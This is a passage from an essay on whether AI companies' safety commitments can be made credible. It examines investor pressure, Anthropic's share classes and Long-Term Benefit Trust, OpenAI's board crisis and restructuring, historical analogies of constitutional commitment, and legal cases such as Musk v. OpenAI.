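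### Will investors tolerate a costly promise?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that developers of the most advanced AI models will not keep promises that cost more than they bring in. Only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay for these models, and they have to justify enormous spending. They are unlikely to spend billions on a model if they believe its developer might refuse to release it for reasons beyond legal liability, and they can give their money and computing power to a different developer. A developer that wants to stay among the leaders must therefore maximise profit, whatever its founders intended, or lose its place to one that does. Hermle and Leicht accepted that safety is often profitable, since customers want reliable products.

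In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes a forecast that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". She thinks the withdrawal of the pause pledge proved the forecast right. It did come true, but the withdrawal is weaker evidence for the forecasters' explanation, which was dependence on investors. Anthropic blamed rivals and the lack of regulation, and no investor is known to have demanded the change. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind its rivals also becomes less attractive to investors.

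The argument also assumes that funders can move their money easily. Few developers can build leading models, so investors who want a share in the industry may have to accept those developers' conditions. A popular company can often afford to keep some principles that cost it money, and a reputation for caution may help it hire researchers and win cautious customers. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* describes investors' role in the race between developers as unclear and in need of study.

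One test came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, despite having a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts and said the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither decision was final, and no final ruling has been found.

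Investors were divided. Reuters reported in March that some were pressing for a settlement, while Microsoft, an investor as well as a supplier, supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic kept its restrictions and still raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This counts against any claim that investors will always penalize a company for keeping a costly promise.

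The dispute is much weaker evidence against what Hermle and Leicht actually argued. The contract was worth less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The larger threatened losses either did not happen or were offset by growth in other sales, and the dispute brought the company favourable publicity. Refusing one customer's demands also costs a company far less than withholding a new model from all its customers.

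The second test is more relevant. On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent, but the rise does not by itself show that investors reward caution.

One day's trading can't support that. The whole market rose, with the Nasdaq up 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's shares had also gained 11 per cent the previous Friday, before the announcement. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes Monday's rise to a continuing rebound in AI companies, after Anthropic's shares lost 26.5 per cent in their first four days. A fall of 26.5 per cent followed by rises of 11 and 15.9 per cent leaves a share about 5 per cent below where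 it started.

There was other news about Anthropic. MarketBeat lists the company's addition to a widely used share index, which obliges some funds to buy the shares, and the analyst's forecast that revenue would keep growing, but counts the training delay as bad news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reports in *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* that Anthropic published four papers on theoretical attacks on encryption that same Monday, and links later gains to interest in that research.

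The timing is another reason for doubt. After the announcement, the shares opened about 7 per cent higher, were up about 10.5 per cent around midday and closed up 15.9 per cent. If investors had been reacting only to the delay, most of the rise should have come early, since they had already read the news.

We can see from the price that investors did not panic. A large fall would have supported Hermle and Leicht, even with so much else happening, but there wasn't one. Investors may, however, have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models in the meantime, so the delay postponed future revenue without interrupting current revenue.

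Vernon's argument suggests a further reason for caution about this test. Amodei announced the delay after the share sale had closed. The new shareholders could sell their shares, but they couldn't take their $81 billion back, and the founders had enough votes to outvote them. Anthropic was unusually independent of its investors at that moment, which let it slow down but would also have let it break a promise to them. It still needed its computing suppliers' future deliveries. A harder test would be a delay long enough for customers to leave for a rival's better model while Anthropic still owed SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month.

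## Rules inside the organisation

Anthropic's charter gives its founders extra votes, so they can outvote the people who bought its shares in November 2026. A charter is an internal rule, like a country's constitution or a party's statutes. Lenders mostly protect the promises made to them, but an internal rule can give power to someone whose job is to protect a promise made to others.

Such rules divide authority. A chief executive who can both break a promise and rewrite it has nobody to persuade. If she needs the consent of a board, and the board needs the consent of a trust, she must persuade both. The independence of these bodies matters as much as their number. Suppose, using invented figures, that three bodies must approve a breach, each would do so 60 per cent of the time, and they decide independently. All three would then approve it only 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).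 If the same people control two of the bodies, the chance rises to 36 per cent, because those two approvals are in effect one decision.

Rules can also be made harder to amend by requiring more votes. If the person who made the promise controls three votes on a seven-member board, they need one more to change a rule by simple majority, but three more if the change requires six. The higher threshold also blocks justified changes. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end the session and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, and Poland struggled to reform its taxes and army while its neighbours grew stronger.

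### England after 1688

English public debt provides the best-known evidence that internal rules can make a ruler's promises credible. The Stuart kings borrowed money and often repaid it late or not at all. Charles I dismissed a chief justice who would not endorse a forced loan, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt. Lenders knew that a king could do this again, so they lent little and at high interest rates.

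In 1688 and 1689 leading politicians helped drive out James II and gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. Parliament now met every year, controlled taxation and could check how the crown spent its money. A law of 1701 stopped future monarchs from dismissing judges at will. The crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many lenders had seats or friends in Parliament.

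In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that these limits made the government much more creditworthy. The crown gained by giving up choices, as Schelling's house buyer did. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the 1690s, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

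The dates do not fit the summary neatly. The 14 per cent rate came four years after the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterwards, and moved with wars more than with constitutional reforms. The government borrowed so much in the 1690s partly because it was fighting France.

The political scientist David Stasavage raised a different objection, that Parliament could stop the king from defaulting but nothing stopped Parliament itself from voting to default. He argued that lenders' safety depended on which party was in control. The Whigs included many of the government's creditors, while the Tories drew more of their support from landowners, whose taxes paid the interest. In 1710, when Queen Anne was turning against her Whig ministers, directors of the Bank of England warned her that dismissing the ministers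 would damage public credit. Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply under the Whigs, and that cheap credit became secure only after 1715, when they began decades in power.

North and Weingast's argument still holds, but in a weaker form. The new rules moved the decision from the king to Parliament, but whether that protected lenders depended on who sat in Parliament. So when a company gives a board or trust the power to stop it from breaking a promise, we should also ask who chooses the board members or trustees and what they care about.

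### Who will punish a breach?

A ruler with an army can ignore a written rule unless other people punish him for breaking it. Weingast models this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) with one ruler and two groups of citizens who can overthrow him only if they act together.

In a made-up example, two groups have 8 each, and the ruler takes 3 from the first. A group that resists him loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If the first group resists alone, it fails and ends up with 4, whereas giving in would leave it with 5. The second group keeps 8 if it stays quiet and would have only 7 if it helped. So the second group stays quiet, the first gives in, and the ruler keeps the 3 he took.

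The groups can do better if they expect to live under this ruler for years. The second group may then give up 1 today to avoid losing 3 later, provided it trusts the first to return the favour. But both have to recognise the same act as a breach and expect the other to respond. Weingast thought a constitution's main use was to settle this in advance. In his reading of 1688, the Tories had gone along with royal attacks on the Whigs, but when James II threatened them too, the two parties joined forces and wrote down the limits that a king must not cross.

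*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), by the economist Roger Myerson, explains why a leader might want people around him who can remove him. A would-be ruler needs captains to fight for him, and they will fight only if they expect a reward. After the victory he would gain by cheating any one of them, and the others might never hear of it. A leader whom nobody could remove would therefore have trouble finding anyone to put him in power. Myerson showed that a would-be ruler can recruit more support if he holds a court where the captains meet, learn how he has treated each of them, and can jointly remove him.

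Myerson's court protects the captains who attend it but does little for peasants, or for anyone else who received a promise and can't attend. AI developers' promises to act for humanity have the same problem, since humanity can't coordinate to punish developers who break them. A board or trust has to punish them on humanity's behalf, and it needs the support of people the company can't do without.

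### OpenAI's directors and their staff

OpenAI's founders built their promise into the organisation by making it a non-profit. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it left the non-profit's board in charge. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and investors had to accept that the mission came before their profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

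On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Microsoft and venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the staff held valuable equity. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had voted him out stayed on the board.

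The directors kept the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI company without its researchers. The staff could easily coordinate by signing an open letter and watching the number of signatures rise. Microsoft's offer to hire them made it easy to carry out their threat to leave. In Weingast's terms, the people best able to act together did so against the directors, who were supposed to enforce the rule.

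The staff had a reasonable defence. The directors explained the dismissal in one vague sentence and said little more, so employees could not tell whether Altman had broken any rule. Many believed that the company's collapse would destroy both the mission and the value of their shares. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors' defenders reply that a board can't supervise safety or anything else if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it.

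According to Gioino, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think more broadly that guardians who can override investors may hurt both the investors and the mission. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing the Israeli licensee's contract. In response, American states sold their holdings in Unilever, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to make the sales the board had wanted to end.

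Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. This very small sample depends on a narrow definition, since Danish foundations have controlled large listed companies for generations. In 2025 the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk forced out the chairman and most of the independent directors after a disagreement over how quickly to change the board. Its reasons were largely commercial, so the case doesn't prove that guardians can defend a costly social promise. But the foundation had a majority of the votes and a huge stake in the company, and the staff did not revolt. OpenAI's directors had no money at stake and lacked the support of the company's staff.

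### What OpenAI's non-profit kept

The October 2025 recapitalisation left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with several formal powers. It appoints and can remove every director of the new public benefit corporation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or hold back a model, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI accepted these terms in its negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

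On paper, the Foundation is stronger than most guardians because its committee can stop a particular release without replacing anyone. But it owns about a quarter of the company, which gives it a financial reason to want the models sold.

The weak point is the Foundation's independence from the company. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Gioino quotes Fried's claim that Altman selected the current board himself. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would not sit on the company's board. This helps a little, but if most Foundation directors are also company directors, the two boards are close to being a single veto player. Fried does not expect reckless conduct from the current directors. He worries more about their successors, and thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to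 loosen the terms if those terms get in the way of a share sale.

### Five kinds of Anthropic share

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* how five trustees with no financial stake would choose a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders.

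The result is a company with five kinds of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
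| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class T share carries the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has no vote on other shareholder business. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They influence the company by advising its directors and choosing most of them.

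The Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, which is enough to decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on, including the other three board seats. Its number of votes adjusts to maintain that percentage. If the Class A shares have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has 1,004. If Anthropic issues enough new stock to double the Class A votes to 2,000, the Class F share has 2,008. The founders can therefore sell or give away their own stock without losing control.

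Anthropic's founders own only about 10 per cent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that they split their holdings fairly evenly, so without extra votes none of them would have had much influence once the public bought shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where the share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk.

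Dario Amodei can't direct the Class F share alone. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. This is something like Myerson's court, because seven people who know each other well can see how their leader behaves and vote against him. But outsiders can't attend, and the court protects their interests only as far as the founders share them.

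### Who can override the trust?

A guardian can lose its power if others can change the rule that created it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protected shareholders, and wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

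They gave no figure for that supermajority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength while such details stayed unpublished. If a few large investors could assemble the votes, the trustees might hesitate to do anything those investors disliked. Fried saw the investors' power to end the trust, which Gioino calls a kill switch, as a strength. He told her it would make the trustees push the company in a certain direction without going too far.

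Both arguments came before the Class F share, which seems to have moved this power towards the founders. If an override counts votes in the usual way, outside shareholders, who have less than 49.9 per cent, can't reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders have a little over half, so they also need allies to reach the supermajority the charter requires. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Press reports on the prospectus don't give the exact majority required, which is a serious gap, because a 60 per cent threshold would protect the trust much less than an 85 per cent one.

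Employees therefore matter more than their limited Class E votes might suggest. They would also have to carry out the board's decisions, and many own stock. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control can end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two periods total 540 days, or about a year and a half. With only three founders left, two would form a majority and could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, although Libnanews adds that some decisions need a higher threshold.

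Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders elect three directors and decide general matters, while the trust keeps its right to choose the other four. Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Because the terms are staggered, neither a hostile buyer nor shareholders with good reason to be angry could easily replace the directors quickly.

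The trust should therefore gain power as the founders leave, so it matters a lot who the trustees are. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat was empty in October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post by a critic of the company, makes a similar complaint about at least one director the trust appointed.

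Stasavage argues that Parliament protected lenders when the Whigs ran it. Similarly, a trust will protect a safety promise only if its members think the promise is worth a large loss of revenue. People with experience of governments and big institutions may be better than specialists at standing up to a chief executive, and OpenAI's directors would have benefited from more of that skill. But as trustees, they will depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

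### What public-benefit status lets shareholders enforce

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, because an investor who sues them over it will find it hard to win.

The law does much less for someone who thinks the directors have neglected safety. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A campaigning investor could afford that, but a customer, a worried neighbour or an employee with little stock could not bring the case. Even a qualifying shareholder would have to show more than a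 bad decision, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the matter, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

Suppose Anthropic's directors carefully weigh a risky model's danger against its benefits and revenue, then release it. They have probably met their duty, and they would probably also have met it by withholding the model. The company's status as a public benefit corporation therefore permits either choice, so whether the promise is kept depends on the people who decide.

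Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company give up the status with board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. The founders' Class F stock could provide the shareholder vote, but they would still need approval from a board on which the trust's appointees form the majority.

### If the trustees wanted to withhold a model

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that would bring in $20 billion a year. The trustees think it is too dangerous to sell, but all seven founders think the safeguards are good enough.

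The trustees can't forbid the release outright. Their first chance to stop it is the trust's veto over a Risk Report that relies mainly on what rivals are doing. The founders could avoid the veto by arguing that the safeguards are adequate, which they sincerely believe in this example. The board could also amend the scaling policy without the trust's consent.

The trustees would then turn to the directors. If all four directors they elect agree, the board can vote four to three to hold the model back, provided the decision needs only a simple majority. Gioino reports that some board decisions require more. If one of the four sides with the founders, the trustees can replace that director. The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit explains, but a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. So the trustees would prevail at first, if they were willing to go that far.

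The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share has no vote on those four seats. They would have to override the trust, which would require support from the employees or another large group of shareholders. A model worth $20 billion a year would make everyone's stock much more valuable. The founders could also tell employees that the trustees had misunderstood the evidence, and the employees would know the founders far better than they knew the trustees.

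They might not need a formal vote. If the founders and a few hundred researchers threatened to leave, the trustees would face the same choice OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, but while public shareholders watched the share price fall. The threat would be less convincing than the one at OpenAI, because Anthropic's compute contracts and most of its stock value would stay behind, and no rival could easily absorb the whole company. But the trustees would probably still give way unless many employees agreed with them.

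Whether employees agreed would depend partly on what Anthropic had written down. If a published rule prohibited the sale of this model, the trustees could point to it, and employees who cared about the promise would know that their colleagues were reading the same rule. If the rule left the decision to judgement, each employee would have to decide alone whether the founders had broken the promise. The withdrawal of the pause pledge weakens the trustees' position because the old wording would have given them a much clearer breach to name than the present policy does.

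### Founder control

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. Its strongest argument is that without the Class F share, outside shareholders could elect three directors, pass resolutions and perhaps assemble the votes to end the trust. Few of them bought the stock to slow AI down. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company says the structure makes unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors harder. Investors who want a risky release can't outvote the founders if they oppose it.

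The founders have also given some evidence of sincerity. They left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces what they gain from a higher share price. They need four votes out of seven, so one founder who loses interest in safety can't redirect the company alone. A board with the founders' support is also less likely to lose the support of its staff over a weekend, as OpenAI's did.

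The objection is that the arrangement leaves the people who made the promise in charge of keeping it. In North and Weingast's account, the crown's promises became believable because it handed powers to others. Anthropic did that in 2023 by creating the trust, but in 2026 it gave its founders votes they had never had before. The pledge to give equity away also leaves the founders with a large financial temptation. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so after giving away 80 per cent they would keep about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each. Anthropic warns that the founders' interests may differ from other shareholders', and nothing guarantees that they will match the public's either.

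Mistakes are as much a problem as greed. Founders who sincerely believe the world is safer with their company in front will find it easy to conclude that the next model has to be released. Nobody else can outvote them on general matters, and while the employees share their view, the trustees can't resist them for long.

Founder control therefore protects the promise from investors but does little to protect it if the founders change their minds. For Anthropic, a change of mind among its leaders looks like the larger danger at the moment, since the decision to end the pause pledge seems to have come from them and not from investors. Anthropic could reduce that danger without giving shareholders more power by requiring the trust's consent before weakening the scaling policy. The trust can already veto some Risk Reports, so this would be a modest extension of its power, but it would also let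 four or five unelected trustees block a change that turned out to be right.

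## Enforcement by law and courts

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders and, with enough allies, its trustees, but they can't overrule a court. A court can also impose a penalty long after the people who relied on a promise have lost all other power over the person who made it. But a court can do this only if someone with the right to sue shows that the law enforces that kind of promise, and the law doesn't enforce most promises that people make on the way to power.

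### A promised referendum

In April 2004 Tony Blair promised British voters a referendum on a proposed constitution for the European Union. Labour repeated the promise in its 2005 election manifesto. French and Dutch voters then rejected the constitution, and European governments negotiated the Lisbon Treaty, which made many of the same changes by amending the existing treaties. Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, decided to ratify it without a referendum. Stuart Wheeler, a businessman, sued the government and lost in the High Court (*Wheeler, R (on the application of) v Office of the Prime Minister*, 2008).

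Wheeler relied on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a public body must keep its promises unless it has a good reason not to. Courts sometimes apply it. In 1983 judges quashed an order removing an illegal entrant from Hong Kong because officials had promised to hear such people's cases individually and had not let him explain why he should stay.

The government's easiest defence was that Blair had promised a referendum on the constitution, not on a later treaty. Wheeler replied that the promise covered any treaty with equivalent effect. A parliamentary committee had called the new treaty "substantially equivalent" to the old one, while the government's lawyers cited a scholar's list of 35 differences of substance. The judges were willing to compare the texts, but they thought that only a political judgement could settle whether the differences were large enough to justify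 dropping the referendum, and that a promise that depended on such a judgement was too unclear to enforce. A government can therefore escape a promise by replacing the subject of the promise with something similar.

Even a clear promise would not have helped Wheeler. The judges held that a promise of a referendum "lies so deep in the macro-political field" that courts should stay out. They compared it to a new government's promise to call another election after three years, which they thought no court would enforce. They relied partly on the scholarship case that Stokes describes, which distinguished broad policy questions from promises to a few identifiable people. In 1999, for example, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular home for life. A founding platform, by contrast, addresses everyone and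 usually concerns general policy.

Another obstacle was that only Parliament could authorise a referendum, so Wheeler ended up asking the judges to make ministers introduce a bill. The judges refused to interfere in Parliament's business. They also noted that ministers would have been free to vote against the bill even if the court had made them introduce it.

Courts have good reasons for this restraint, because governments need to be able to change policy and a court hears only from the parties in front of it. The judges left the matter to Parliament and the voters, but this was a weak remedy. The treaty took effect in December 2009, five months before the next general election. By then the Conservative leader, David Cameron, had dropped his own "cast-iron guarantee" of a referendum because every member state had ratified the treaty. Voters could still punish Labour by electing the Conservatives,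 but that wouldn't get them the referendum.

### When the law binds a company

An AI developer's safety pledge is also made to the public at large, and no general rule requires a company to keep its public promises. Four areas of law sometimes do, and each protects different people. The descriptions here follow American law, which covers most of the leading developers.

Contract law generally enforces a promise if someone gave something in exchange for it. A safety policy on a website usually isn't part of any exchange. A large customer could insist on including the policy in its purchase contract, but the customer could later agree to waive it, and the public would have no say. American courts can also enforce a promise without an exchange if the promiser should have expected someone to rely on it and that person was harmed by doing so. A researcher who turned down another job because of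 Anthropic's pause pledge might try this argument, but the case would be hard to win because Anthropic said from the start that the policy would change over time.

Charitable trust law applies when someone gives property for a stated public purpose. Those who hold the property must use it for that purpose, even if they later find a better use. Because the trust benefits the public at large, the state's attorney general normally enforces it. Charitable trust law comes closest to what a safety pledge needs, but it covers only charitable assets.

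Consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers about things that affect their choices. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, then did so, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. It settled the case and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case matters for amendment power because the FTC objected to the company applying its new policy to people who had handed over their information under the old one. Like Kydland and Prescott's inventor, these customers had relied on a promise that could later be changed, but in this case the law protected them. Someone who only felt safer because of an AI company's pledge would find it harder to show a comparable loss.

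Since Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, securities law has allowed investors to sue if the company's prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to the value of the shares. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, but a false statement that it had carried out particular tests would put the company at greater legal risk. But investors generally recover only their financial losses, so shareholders would have little to recover if a company broke a safety promise and its profits and share price rose as a result.

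Consumer and securities law mostly punish false statements about the present, not changes of mind. A promise can contain such a statement because whoever makes it implies that they intend to keep it. In an English case of 1885 about a misleading company prospectus, Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind was "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". An insincere promise can therefore be fraud from the moment it is made. But proving this takes evidence of what the promiser was thinking at the time, such as the recording of Gyurcsány, and such evidence is rare.

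### Facebook's false statements about WhatsApp

In May 2017 the European Union's competition regulator fined Facebook €110 million for giving it false information when Facebook bought WhatsApp. People often misremember the fine as a punishment for breaking a promise to keep the two services' data apart.

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Facebook told the Commission twice when seeking approval for the purchase in 2014 that it would be unable to match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts reliably and automatically. It said so in the notification form and in reply to a question. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission then found that automatic matching had already been technically possible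 in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this.

The European Commission fined Facebook for the two incorrect or misleading statements and found the company at least negligent. It did not fine Facebook for linking the accounts, and it treated any privacy or consumer protection issues as separate. If matching the accounts really had been impossible in 2014 and Facebook's engineers had found a way a year later, the company could have linked them without breaking this rule.

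The fine also did not undo the purchase. In 2014 the Commission had concluded that the deal would not harm competition even if Facebook could match the accounts. It had also considered whether Facebook might put advertising on WhatsApp, which the founders had promised never to do, and saw no competition problem with that either. The Commission's job was to protect competition between companies, so nobody in the process was responsible for protecting the founders' promise to users.

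According to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*, the Commission could have imposed about twice that fine but gave Facebook credit for cooperating. Europe's main consumer organisation regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered its approval of the purchase. Undoing the purchase would have been harsh, since the false statements hadn't changed the decision to approve it. Still, the fine was well under 1 per cent of the roughly $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and would hardly deter a company that expected to gain much from a false answer.

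### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI looked like the best chance for a court to decide whether an AI company had broken its founding promise. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it $38 million in its early years. He first sued in February 2024 and moved the case to a federal court in California that August. He alleged that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman "stole a charity" by turning it into a business.

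Three claims went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk argued that the defendants had breached a charitable trust by using his donations for something other than their purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments. He asked the court to order the defendants to pay more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

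OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. They also argued that the mission had not changed and that a non-profit board was still in charge. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and that one pointed to the value it had created for the non-profit. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival, since Musk had meanwhile founded a competitor, xAI.

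On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it at once and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, OpenAI argued that Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Counting back from August 2024 gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022, which match those in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021. Musk testified that he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation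 in 2023, but the jurors concluded that he had known of the conduct he sued over as early as 2021.

The jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI never decided whether the company had broken its promise. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, describes the verdict form, on which the question of timing came first and jurors were to skip the remaining questions if they answered yes. OpenAI's lawyer overstated the result when he presented it as proof that the suit was hypocritical, and so did Musk when he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves.

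Musk announced an appeal on the day of the verdict. But a party usually can't appeal until a court has dealt with the whole case, and his remaining claims, mainly that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, were still before the same judge. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reports that by mid-August the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to help the two sides settle everything. Headlines that summer about an appeal against OpenAI referred to a different case, in which xAI alleged theft of trade secrets. If Musk does appeal the May decision, he will have a hard time, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what a person knew and when. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge hinted an appeal would be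 difficult.

Deadlines like these make founding promises harder to enforce, because companies often abandon such promises gradually, and the time limit can start running before anyone thinks it worth suing. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, accepted investors with capped returns in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025. It would have told a donor who sued in 2019 that the cap and the non-profit's control protected the mission, but it might tell a donor who waited until the cap was gone that the real change had come years earlier.

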